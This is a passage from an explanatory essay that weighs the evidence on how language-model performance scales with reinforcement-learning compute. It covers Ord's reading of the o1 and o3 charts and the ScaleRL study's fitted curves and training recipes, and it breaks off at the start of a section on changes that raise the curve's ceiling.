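# Returns to reinforcement-learning compute in language models: what the curves published after o1 show

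## The claim that RL compute returns little, and how a training curve can test it

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in stages. The oldest, pretraining, adjusts the model until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large body of text. Since 2024 the leading companies have added a growing stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Each stage uses computation ("compute"), which researchers measure in arithmetic operations or hours of processor time. In the past, more pretraining compute has reliably produced better models, but it is less clear how much models improve with more RL compute. The answer affects how fast AI systems improve and what they cost to run, and companies have published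 little of the data needed to settle it.

### Where the compute goes

RL and pretraining differ in what the model learns from. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes RL as updating a model with reward feedback on its own sampled responses, whereas imitation training has it copy demonstrations. Mathematics and programming suit RL because a program can compare a final number with the known answer or run the code against test cases. In the paper's own experiments, which were small by industry standards, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems at every training step, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The software then adjusted the model in favour of the answers that scored well. Two hundred such steps would produce about 1.6 million answers. RL compute is all the compute used for this kind of training after pretraining, including the compute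 used to generate the answers.

A model trained with RL on hard problems writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call this text its chain of thought, and it makes up most of the tokens the model generates. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, the company's first "reasoning model", credits RL with teaching the model to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try a different approach when one fails.

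Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model on a question. A company pays for it every time somebody asks a question, whereas it pays for RL once per model. A user can raise inference compute by allowing a longer chain of thought, or by having the model attempt the same question many times and choosing among the results. OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-problem exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. The model solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts.

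Charts of either kind nearly always put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right is an order of magnitude, or a tenfold increase. On an ordinary axis, every run but the largest would be bunched at the left edge. The logarithmic scale also makes the results look better, because a straight line means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Compute therefore has to rise exponentially for accuracy to rise linearly, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns about the o1 charts in particular. Small differences in slope also matter a great deal. If one line is half as steep as another, a gain that takes 100x the compute on the steeper line takes 10,000x on the shallower one.

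### Ord's reading of the o1 and o3 charts

That last piece of arithmetic is central to Toby Ord's argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, starts from two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. Both show the model's pass rate on AIME, the share of problems it solves in one attempt, averaged over attempts. One plots the rate against RL compute and the other against inference compute. The points in each lie close to a straight line, which Ord takes to be the middle of a longer S-curve. Using 100x more inference compute raises the pass rate from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100x more RL compute raises it from about 33% to about 66%. At the RL rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000x more compute.

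OpenAI had removed the numbers from both compute axes, and Ord inferred the 100x span from the axes. His revised November 2025 preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a later version of the chart with relative compute marked, which confirms the span. The absolute amounts remain unpublished.

A second chart, from the launch video of o1's successor o3, extends the curve. It uses another edition of AIME, and the score rises from about 26% to 88% over three orders of magnitude of o1's training compute and one more of o3's. Ord draws a line for "20% to 80% in 10,000x" across the chart, and the points follow it fairly well. *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, is more cautious than Ord about the horizontal axis. It says the axis is "most likely" RL compute, as the presenters explained nothing beyond the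 graph. Its reasoning seems sound, because the earliest o1 point has four orders of magnitude less compute than o3 and still scores around 25%, which would be implausible if the axis showed total training compute.

A bigger problem is that the last stretch of that curve may also reflect longer reasoning at inference. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude. If the o3 points come from a model that reasoned for longer, that accounts for some of their higher scores, and the return to RL alone was lower than the chart suggests. The o1 stretch covers a single model, but answers may have lengthened there too.

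Another of Ord's checks does hold answer length fixed. On a chart of score against tokens used, o3 matches o1's score with about a third of the tokens. Since o3 had about ten times the RL compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute improved scores about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. Ord finds the same threefold saving between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The GPT-5 comparison is weak evidence because OpenAI has not said how much RL compute went into GPT-5. Ord notes only that the saving would be consistent with another tenfold increase. Successive models also differ in data and design, so comparing them can lead us to attribute to RL improvements that had other causes.

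From here Ord extends the argument to pretraining. The steps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 100x more pretraining compute, and he uses "GPT level" for a jump of that size. The conversion runs as follows:

- One GPT-level jump takes 100x more pretraining compute.
- 100x more training compute is worth roughly 1,000x more inference compute. Ord takes this rate from Andy Jones (2021), who worked with board games, and from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI (2023).
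- 1,000x is three orders of magnitude of inference, and RL needs twice as many, so the jump takes six orders of magnitude of RL: 1,000,000x.

Ord presents this as an educated guess. It deserves less confidence than the reading of the o1 chart because it combines an exchange rate drawn partly from board games with a ratio read off a few plotted points.

The rest of the argument is that scaling up RL was inexpensive only while RL was a tiny addition to pretraining. Suppose, as Ord does for illustration, that o1's RL brought total training compute to 1.01 times the pretraining figure. Ten times as much RL brings it to 1.1 times, an increase of less than a tenth. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase takes the total from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5, and each later one multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ord cites a launch chart for Grok 4 as a sign that xAI's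 RL compute had matched its pretraining compute by July 2025. He estimates that RL compute had by then grown about 1,000,000x, enough for one GPT-level jump by his own conversion rate, while at most doubling the cost of training. He estimates that another 1,000,000x would multiply the total cost by about as much.

He forecast that a further tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which he saw "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The November revision allows "another jump or two" from a 10x or 100x increase. The University of Oxford's repository lists the preprint as not peer reviewed.

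### Four claims inside the pessimistic reading

Ord's view, the pessimistic reading from here on, combines claims that stand or fall on different evidence.

- The slope claim: on a logarithmic axis, performance rises about half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute. A steeper RL curve from a better-designed run would count against it, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that a few dots from o1 and o3 cannot exclude one.
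- The length claim: most of the benefit of RL arrives through longer answers, so that whoever uses the model has to pay for it again at inference. This goes back to an essay Ord published earlier the same month, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.
- The cost claim: RL is cheap to scale only while it is small beside pretraining, and becomes expensive once the two match.
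- The jump claim: a GPT-level improvement through RL compute alone is out of reach.

The cost claim is the most secure, because it is arithmetic and holds for any slope. Evidence can settle when a given developer reaches the matching point. Epoch AI reaches much the same conclusion from growth rates. RL compute was growing tenfold every few months around the time of o3, but once it makes up a large part of training, it can grow no faster than total training compute, which grows about 4x a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take around 20 months.

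The jump claim is the most fragile because any error in the slope claim enters it in an exponent. In the discussion under the forum version of *How well does RL scale?*, a commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob accepted that the effect was real but guessed that RL was worse than pretraining by a power of 1.5 to 2, where Ord's figures imply a power of 3. Jacob's guess would cut the RL compute needed for a GPT-level jump from 1,000,000x to between 1,000x and 10,000x (my calculation), which would still be very expensive.

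The slope and length claims also fit together less well than they seem to. Ord compares o3 with o1 at equal answer length and finds that ten times more RL compute improves scores as much as about three times more inference compute. At the rate AIME scores rise with inference compute, that is about 15 points. The training charts show about 16 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. If answers also grew longer along those charts, and longer answers supply most of the gain, the charts should be clearly steeper than the equal-length comparison. The readings are too coarse to support a firm conclusion, but by themselves they do not support the length claim.

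Another commenter in the same discussion questioned whether RL should be measured against inference. The commenter argued that extra inference on an old model eventually stops helping, and that the purpose of RL is to raise the level at which that happens. On this view, an exchange rate between RL and inference is meaningful only for scores that both can reach. Ord agreed that RL makes longer chains of thought productive and said he thought most of its value lay there, but he maintained that the developer still pays for the longer chains at deployment. He also conceded that his concluding remark that the industry may have lost its ability to turn compute into intelligence came across more strongly than he intended. The objection doesn't undermine the slope claim for AIME scores between 20% and 80%, but it weakens the case for drawing a general conclusion about RL from that claim.

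### Two units for comparing curves

Other developers and academic groups have published RL curves on different benchmarks, over different ranges of compute and from different starting scores. Comparing them with Ord's figures requires a common unit, such as points per tenfold, which is the rise in percentage points divided by the number of orders of magnitude of compute. For o1's RL curve, this is (66 − 33) / 2, or 16.5 points per tenfold.

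A score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so any curve must flatten near those limits, and its slope in percentage points depends on which part is measured. Using log-odds reduces this problem. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing, or ln(p / (1 − p)) for a pass rate p. They are −1.39 at 20%, 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%. The inference curve rises from 20% to 80% over two orders of magnitude of compute, so it gains 2.77 units, or 1.39 per tenfold increase.

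| Curve on AIME | Score | Orders of magnitude | Points per tenfold | Log-odds per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, more inference compute | 20% to 80% | 2 | 30 | 1.39 |
| o1, more RL compute | 33% to 66% | 2 | 16.5 | 0.69 |
| o1 and o3 joined, more RL compute | 26% to 88% | 4 | 15.5 | 0.76 |

The last two columns are calculated from Ord's approximate readings, and he does not use log-odds himself. A rise of 0.69 in log-odds doubles the odds, and a rise of 1.39 quadruples them. On these charts, ten times more RL compute doubled o1's odds of solving an AIME problem, and ten times more inference compute quadrupled them. The RL slope is about half the inference slope in either unit.

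Doubling the odds takes a model from 50% to 67%, from 90% to 95%, or from 5% to just under 10%. Someone who measured only percentage points would conclude that RL worked several times better in the first case, although the underlying improvement was the same. The joined o1 and o3 curve shows this effect on a small scale. It is slightly steeper than the o1 curve alone in log-odds but slightly shallower in points, which might suggest that returns had begun to shrink. The joined curve ends at 88%, where the same gain in log-odds adds fewer points.

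There is also a formal reason to prefer log-odds. Suppose the pass rate follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute C that runs from 0% to 100%:

p = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C_mid is the compute at which the model reaches half the total gain, and the exponent B sets how steep the curve is. The log-odds of the fraction of the gain reached are B × ln(C / C_mid). Plotted against log compute, this is a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 2.3 × B anywhere on the curve. Ord's figures work out to a B of about 0.30 for o1's RL and 0.60 for inference.

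Log-odds do not remove every difference between benchmarks. If a curve levels off at a ceiling well below 100%, its log-odds slope shrinks as it nears that ceiling, so no single slope describes the whole curve. The spread of difficulty also matters, because on a benchmark where half the problems are trivial and half are hopeless, the score will stay near 50% whatever the model learns. A 10% or 20% difference between log-odds slopes from different benchmarks therefore means very little, but a factor of two is worth taking seriously.

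### What a curve has to report

A curve can test the slope claim only if its compute axis has numbers, even relative ones. Many published gains are reported without them. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that ratings on CodeForces, a programming contest site, rose from 1,673 for o1 to 2,724 for an early version of o3, and attributes the improvement to further RL. It does not say how much more RL was used, so readers cannot calculate a slope from it.

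The axis should also show compute, not just training steps, because a step can use more compute as training goes on. Ord and the commenter Jacob considered a simple case in which answers lengthen in proportion to the number of steps taken. A run with ten times as many steps then ends with answers ten times as long and uses about 100x the compute. A score that climbs steadily with the logarithm of steps will climb only half as fast with the logarithm of compute. In pretraining, the compute per step does not grow this way. Ord warned that the calculation rests on some large assumptions, but if it is roughly right, lengthening answers could account for a good part of the poor slope, and a developer might recover some of the lost slope by keeping answers short during training.

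For the same reason, a training curve should come with the length of the answers at each point, or at least the limit on length. Without that, readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from better reasoning at a given length and how much from longer reasoning, which is what the length claim is about. Neither of OpenAI's training charts includes this information.

The curve also needs to cover a wide range of compute. The middle of an S-curve looks very much like a straight line, so one order of magnitude can give a local slope but can hardly show whether returns are holding up or diminishing. The joined o1 and o3 chart covers four orders, which is long by the standards of this literature, but it spans two models, and a change of recipe (the full set of choices in an RL run, from the loss function to the filtering of data) can move the curve by itself. The test problems also need to be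 new to the model and sufficiently numerous. On a fifteen-problem exam, each problem is worth nearly 7 points, and averaging over repeated attempts does not enlarge the sample of problems.

The cost claim calls for a further figure that developers rarely disclose, which is RL compute as a share of pretraining compute.

A curve that meets all these conditions can still be a description after the fact, since a flexible enough formula will fit most sets of points. The curve is much more convincing if researchers fit the formula to the early part of a run, record its prediction for the rest, and then finish the run to check it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) did this on problems from the same source as the training problems but held out of training, and followed its prediction to 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

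## The ScaleRL study: a curve with a ceiling, followed to 100,000 GPU-hours

Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and seven colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* in October 2025, the same month as Ord's essay, and gave a talk on it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They wanted a way to choose between RL methods using little compute. If a formula can reliably forecast the rest of a training curve from its first part, a laboratory can try several recipes in small runs and keep the one with the best forecast. They called the recipe they settled on ScaleRL. The study is also useful for measuring the returns to RL compute because it includes a long training curve with numbers on its compute axis, a fixed limit on answer length and a forecast to check the curve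 against.

### The model, the problems and the machines

The main model has 8 billion parameters, which is small compared with commercial systems. Before RL, the team trained it on about 32 billion tokens of reasoning traces, so it had already learned by imitation to write out long solutions. The RL curve therefore starts from a fairly competent model, which may have had less room to improve than one that had only been pretrained.

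For RL the team used Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 at random for validation and trained on the rest. At each step of the standard set-up, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems. Correct answers earned a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, and training favoured answers that scored above the average for their problem. Every 100 steps the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times, and the share of correct answers became one point on the curve. Each point is based on 16,000 answers, so the standard error from random sampling is at most 0.4 percentage points, and the curve is much less noisy than one based on a short exam.

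One pass through the training problems takes about 1,000 steps, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, and longer runs repeat the same problems. The largest run took 7,400 steps, which would be about seven passes at that rate, but its larger batches make the true number higher. More compute in this study therefore means more training on a fixed set of problems, whereas a company scaling up RL would probably add new problems as well.

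The team also limited the model's reasoning to 12,288 tokens in the standard set-up, with another 2,048 for the written solution. When a chain of thought ran too long, the software cut it off at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens and inserted a sentence saying that time was up, after which the model had to answer. This was meant to keep training stable, because runs in which more than about a tenth of the answers hit the limit tended to deteriorate. The cap also makes the curve more informative about the length claim, because answers could lengthen during training only up to the limit. In the largest run, they did lengthen within that limit.

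A standard run used 80 Nvidia GB200 processors, of which 64 wrote answers and 16 updated the model. Four-fifths of the processors were therefore running inference, which helps explain why RL uses so much compute for the amount of learning it produces. A run of 16,000 GPU-hours takes this cluster a little over eight days. GPU-hours include time processors spend waiting for each other, so better-organised software shifts the whole curve to the left even if the model learns no more from each answer.

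### The formula and the gain per tenfold

The team fitted each curve with a saturating sigmoid:

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The left side is the improvement in pass rate after spending compute C. The right side is the largest improvement the run could reach, multiplied by a fraction that rises from 0 toward 1 as C grows. The midpoint C_mid and the exponent B mean the same as in the S-curve fitted earlier to Ord's figures. R_0 is the pass rate at the start of RL, and A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches.

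The earlier S-curve is the special case in which R_0 is 0% and A is 100%. Letting A fall below 100% changes the meaning of the other parameters. For example, B now describes how quickly the model moves from its own floor (R_0) to its own ceiling (A).

The formula gives no single answer to the question of what ten times more compute buys. It depends on where the tenfold increase starts. The most favourable one is centred on the midpoint and runs from C_mid / √10 to C_mid × √10. At its lower end the model has made 1 / (1 + 10^(B/2)) of the total gain, and at its upper end 1 / (1 + 10^(−B/2)). Subtracting one from the other gives

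share of the total gain = (10^(B/2) − 1) / (10^(B/2) + 1).

This is 9/11, or about 82%, for B = 2 and about 52% for B = 1. By the same algebra, going from one-fifth of the total gain to four-fifths takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute.

| Exponent B | Share of gain in the central tenfold | Share in the next tenfold | Compute factor from one-fifth to four-fifths of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (o1's RL curve, from Ord's readings) | 17% | 15% | about 10,000x |
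| 1 | 52% | 21% | 16x |
| 1.70 (the largest ScaleRL run) | 75% | 12% | 5x |
| 2 | 82% | 9% | 4x |

The return to compute can change sharply along the curve. In a hypothetical case, a model starts at a pass rate of 30%, with a ceiling of 60% and an exponent of 2. The tenfold increase in compute centered on the curve's midpoint raises the pass rate from 32.7% to 57.3%, a gain of about 24.5 points. The tenfold increases just before and just after it each add about 2.7 points. RL would therefore appear to scale very well if only the middle increase were measured, and to have stopped working if only the next one were.

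Well above the midpoint, each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about 2^B. With B at 1.70, each doubling removes roughly two-thirds of that distance.

### The largest run

In the largest experiment, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model with ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours, using a batch size of 2,048 instead of 768. The run would have taken 52 days on the standard cluster of 80 processors. The team fitted the sigmoid to measurements between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and extended the curve to 100,000. The later measurements followed the extended curve closely.

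The fitted curve has a ceiling of 64.5%, an exponent of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours. By the formula, three-quarters of the total gain falls between about 3,450 and 34,500 GPU-hours. The team's table of fitted values omits the starting pass rate, so converting the gain into percentage points requires assuming one. The next table shows the conversion for three possible starting rates.

| Stretch of the 8B run | Share of total gain | Points if it starts at 20% | Points if it starts at 30% | Points if it starts at 40% |
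|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,450 to 34,500 GPU-hours (central tenfold) | 75% | 33 | 26 | 18 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 (last tenfold of the run) | 51% | 23 | 18 | 13 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 (the doubling used as a check) | 5% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 (beyond the data) | 2% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

These figures are calculated from the fitted values. Under all three assumptions, the central tenfold increase in compute added more than the 16.5 points per tenfold on o1's RL curve, though only slightly more if the model started at 40%. If it started at 30%, the last tenfold increase added about as much as o1's average. Almost all of that gain came before 50,000 GPU-hours, so the second half of the run added little.

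The team repeated the exercise with Llama-4 Scout, a larger Meta mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the forecast held again up to about 45,000, 2.8 times as far. Scout's exponent of 1.65 is nearly the same as the smaller model's, and the tenfold range of compute centered on its midpoint covers 74% of the total gain. That midpoint comes much earlier than the smaller model's, at 4,242 GPU-hours, and the ceiling is higher, at 71%.

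The study also tested both models on AIME 2024 during training. Their scores rose with compute, so the gains weren't limited to Polaris problems. The paper describes the trend as consistent, with Scout well ahead of the smaller model. But the fitted ceilings and exponents all come from the held-out Polaris problems, and Cheng and colleagues point out that the study's forecasts have only been checked against problems of that kind. The study's small-batch runs give a reason to keep the two measures separate, because scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early while scores on the held-out problems kept improving.

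### How demanding the check was

The forecast for the 100,000 GPU-hour run is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only one doubling of compute. By 50,000 hours the fitted curve had made 93% of its total gain, and it predicted an increase of only one or two points over the rest of the run. A forecast of no further gain would have been off by no more than that. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter article by Nathan Lambert, describes the forecasts as starting from a quarter of the compute, but the team used half for the largest run and about a third for Scout.

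Even so, the check could have failed, because other plausible curves fit the early part of the run and then diverge. The comparisons here assume that the model started at 30%. A straight line on the logarithmic axis, drawn through the sigmoid's values at 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, overshoots by more than four points at 100,000. A power law, which here has the form R_C = A − D / C^B with D a constant, is harder to rule out. The table includes one that levels off at 74% and agrees with the sigmoid at 5,000 and 50,000 hours.

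| Curve, assuming a 30% start | At 100,000 GPU-hours | At 1,000,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid with the fitted values | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Power law levelling off at 74% | 65.5% | 71.3% |
| Straight line on the logarithmic axis | 68.2% | 88.5% |

Each measurement has an error of less than half a point, and the second half of the run includes dozens of measurements, so a four-point gap would be obvious and a two-point gap should be visible. The close match is good evidence that returns had fallen sharply by 100,000 GPU-hours. It is weaker evidence that the model would stop improving at 64.5%, because the sigmoid and the power law are seven points apart after another tenfold increase in compute, and no run has gone that far.

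The 74% in this comparison comes from the team's fit of a power law, the usual choice for pretraining curves. The power law gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the stretch from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 74% when fitted from 5,000 hours onwards. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times. The power law gave a similar ceiling only when the team restricted the fit to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, so it could not be used to forecast from a short early run.

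There are mathematical reasons for this. A power law falls without limit as compute approaches zero, but a pass rate cannot, so a power law can describe only the later part of the curve. Researchers can discard the early part of a pretraining curve, but an RL run yields so few measurements (about 75 in the largest one) that discarding many of them leaves little to fit. At high compute the sigmoid becomes a power law with D = (A − R_0) × C_mid^B, so the team's argument for the sigmoid is mainly that it fits early data better. The argument is good, although the researchers judged the power law against a ceiling that the run had approached but not passed.

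They also refitted the sigmoid to different parts of the largest run:

| GPU-hours used in the fit | Ceiling A | Exponent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 64.5% | 1.70 |
| 0 to 50,000 | 64.5% | 1.70 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 64.5% | 1.67 |
| 0 to 100,000 | 65.5% | 1.56 |

Including the earliest measurements in the fit makes no difference here. Adding the second half of the run to the fit raises the ceiling by one point and lowers the exponent, which suggests that the curve bent slightly more gently than the forecast implied. The change is small enough to be noise. When the team trained three separate ScaleRL models in the standard set-up, the fitted ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points either way, and they adopted 2 points as their margin of error. They give no such margin for the exponent, which is harder to estimate because it shifts whenever the ceiling does. They also did not repeat the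 100,000-hour run, so its exact values come from a single attempt.

Most of the fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours. The team found that pass rates climb quickly during the first pass through the problems and then follow the sigmoid, and that unstable recipes behave erratically at the start. The refits show that leaving out these hours was harmless for the largest run. The omission matters more when estimating the gain from a small amount of RL. Lambert notes that a model often makes about 80% of its gain in the first few steps. If so, these fits describe the highest-return part of RL least well.

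### Why the curve levels off

The team states the formula for a fixed model and fixed training data, so the ceiling is where this model would end up if it kept training on these problems with this recipe. It doesn't measure how far RL can take language models in general.

The training method suggests why such a ceiling might form. The model learns from differences between its 16 answers to a problem. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. As training proceeds, the model gets all 16 right on more of the problems. ScaleRL permanently drops a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time, which saves compute but does not add anything new to learn from. The model may never answer the hardest remaining problems correctly, so it may learn nothing from those either. A fixed set of problems therefore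 becomes less useful to a model as it keeps training on them. The study did not test whether this accounts for the ceiling, but if it does, new problems of suitable difficulty would raise the ceiling.

Lambert counts the lack of information about data among the study's main gaps. In his experience, an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to solve most Polaris-type problems by imitating reasoning traces, so stronger models may need harder problems. He calls for a replication across different datasets. He also thinks we can learn less about the nature of models from these curves than from pretraining laws, because accuracy on problems like those used in training is a much more bounded measure than text prediction. He sees the curves as mainly useful for deciding which algorithm to use for a long training run.

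The recipe also matters, because some recipes level off lower than others. According to the team's conference slides for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, longer training cannot make up for a recipe's low ceiling.

### The ScaleRL curve beside o1's

The exponents for ScaleRL and o1 are not directly comparable because they describe rises over different ranges. The largest ScaleRL run's exponent of 1.70 describes a rise from the starting pass rate to 64.5%, while the exponent of about 0.30 implied by Ord's reading of o1 assumes a rise from 0% to 100%. A curve with a narrower range can have a high exponent even if the pass rate rises little, so most of the nearly sixfold difference does not reflect faster improvement. Plain log-odds of the pass rate give a common scale. Over its central tenfold increase in compute, the ScaleRL run gains about 1.1 units if the model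 started at 30%, and between 0.75 and 1.4 across the range of starting rates considered above, compared with 0.69 for the o1 curve. The problems also differ, so the comparison is rough, but in its best stretch the ScaleRL run was probably steeper than the o1 curve, perhaps by half.

That counts against treating Ord's slope as a constant of RL, but it does not overturn his slope claim, which concerns the ratio between RL and inference. The study did not test that ratio. To do so, the team would have had to let the same model reason for longer, or answer repeatedly, and plot the results against inference compute.

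Near its ceiling, the ScaleRL curve implies lower returns to compute than Ord's straight line. On Ord's line, moving from 20% to 80% takes a prohibitive but finite 10,000 times more RL compute, whereas the ScaleRL curve never reaches 80% because its ceiling is lower. The o1 and o3 chart shows no levelling off over four orders of magnitude. One possible reason is that OpenAI changed the data and the recipe between the two models, and perhaps during the development of each. A series of steep S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the one before, would look like a single gentle line when plotted together. OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this explanation, but it would reconcile the two sets of results.

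Extending the largest run tenfold would take another 900,000 GPU-hours and, if the sigmoid holds, add a point at most. A developer would do better to spend the money on a different model, new problems or a better recipe.

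## What raises the slope or the ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments

A better recipe can raise the ceiling or reach the same ceiling with less compute. The ScaleRL experiments tested for both. Their results bear on Ord's slope claim because OpenAI has not published the recipe behind the o1 chart, so outsiders cannot tell how much it could be improved.

### Five recipes on one model

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compares ScaleRL with four recipes that other developers had published. The team ran each on the 8-billion-parameter model with the same mathematics problems and checked the forecasts with longer runs.

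- GRPO, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, judges each answer against the other answers to the same problem. The other recipes build on this idea.
- DAPO loosens GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, and discards problems on which all the answers score the same.
- Magistral, from the French company Mistral, resembles DAPO but overlaps the writing of answers with the training.
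- MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, uses a different loss function, CISPO, and does the arithmetic of the model's last layer at higher precision.

ScaleRL combines parts of these recipes and adds no new method. Its fitted ceiling, 61%, was the highest of the five. The longer runs followed the forecasts closely for ScaleRL and MiniMax-M1, the two recipes that share the CISPO loss and the high-precision layer. GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of its answers reached the length limit.

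The comparison favoured ScaleRL because the team chose its components by their results on this model and these validation problems, while the other developers had designed their recipes for other models. The team also had to adapt DAPO. The original version draws new problems until it has a full batch of useful ones, which would have left some processors waiting, so the team started with a larger batch of 1,280 answers and dropped the useless ones. They think this favoured DAPO if anything, but their later experiments show that larger batches slow a model's early progress, so the change may also have made DAPO look less efficient.

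### What the individual changes do

The largest differences came from the loss function, the numerical precision and how the software schedules its work. All three concern the difficulty of training a model on answers that a slightly older version of it generated.

To correct for this, the software divides the probability that the current model gives each token by the probability that the older version gave it. GRPO and DAPO clip this ratio. Once a token in a good answer has become more likely by a set margin (26% in the team's DAPO runs), it drops out of the update. CISPO instead caps each token's weight, which limits its influence but keeps it in the update. A third loss, GSPO, computes one ratio for the whole answer.

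CISPO and GSPO both reached much higher fitted ceilings than DAPO and were easier to tune. DAPO's ceiling rose with its clipping margin up to a point and then fell, whereas CISPO gave much the same result with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO also worked well across a range of settings of the right order of magnitude, but some of its runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from a saved copy fixed the problem for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Llama-4 Scout. The team looked for a bug, found none, and chose CISPO.

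Precision matters because the processors that generate answers and the processors that update the model run different software. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical model weights, and these errors feed into the ratio. The errors are worst in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible token. Doing that layer's arithmetic with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. According to the fitted curves, no amount of compute would lift the lower-precision run to 61%, whereas a nine-point gain on o1's RL curve would take about 3.5x more compute (calculated from Ord's readings).

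In the older scheduling method, the model writes a large batch of answers and the software then makes eight updates from it, so the later updates use answers from an outdated model. Under PipelineRL, the processors that write answers run continuously and switch to new weights after every update, even in the middle of an answer. The training processors pause if they get more than eight updates ahead. This cuts idle time and keeps the answers closer to what the current model would write. The two methods had similar ceilings, but PipelineRL approached its ceiling faster. The team describes this result somewhat inconsistently, as an appendix counts the scheduling method among the few choices that shift the ceiling, while the conference slides list it under training efficiency.

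Two kinds of data filtering also raised the fitted ceiling. The first excludes from the loss average any problem on which all 16 answers score the same. The standard loss includes these problems, which dilutes the useful part of the batch. The second is ScaleRL's rule of retiring problems that the model has nearly mastered. Other choices mattered less. Averaging the loss by problem worked somewhat better than averaging by answer or by token, and three ways of rescaling the rewards performed about equally.

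The ceilings estimated in these comparisons are less reliable than those from the long runs. Most of the experiments lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because the starting recipe broke down soon afterwards. The fits exclude the first 1,500 hours, which leaves less than a threefold range of compute and, at one measurement every 100 steps, fewer than 20 points. Over such a short range, it is hard to distinguish a run that improves slowly from one with a low ceiling.

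### The same changes inside the full recipe

The team then started from the complete ScaleRL recipe, reversed one choice at a time, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the first 8,000 hours of each run, and the results from the second half followed it.

The ceilings of all the variants were within about two points of each other, which is the team's margin of error. That includes the variant with DAPO's loss and the one without the 32-bit layer, although both changes had seemed to move the ceiling a great deal in tests on the weaker starting recipe.

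The remaining difference was in efficiency. With a common ceiling imposed on all the fits, ScaleRL had an exponent of 2.01 and the variant with DAPO's loss had 1.77. By the formula, going from one-fifth to four-fifths of the total gain takes 4.0 times as much compute at the higher exponent and 4.8 times as much at the lower one. That is a useful saving, though far short of what doubling the slope would give. The difference in exponents may also be partly noise. When the team varied the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 while holding the batch size fixed, the fitted exponents ranged from 1.92 to 2.44, and they described those curves as essentially unchanged. The comparison between losses is fairer than the one between numbers of answers, because it uses a common ceiling and the exponent shifts with the fitted ceiling.

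Single changes probably matter so little here because several of them protect against the same failure. Small errors in token probabilities do serious damage when the loss clips tokens at a narrow margin. CISPO tolerates these errors, so the 32-bit layer has less to fix there, while with DAPO it removes some of the errors that would disrupt training. The team argues for keeping both CISPO and the 32-bit layer because a safeguard that is redundant in one setting can make a large difference in another. The 32-bit layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under the full recipe, but it improved results on Scout.

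The short early experiments may also have exaggerated the effects on the ceiling. A fit to 4,000 GPU-hours could underestimate the ceiling when progress is slow, and the leave-one-out runs, which were four times as long, would reveal that error. The study does not separate the two explanations, because it changed the recipe and the length of the runs together.

### Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model

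Three changes did raise the ceiling of the full recipe by more than the margin of error.

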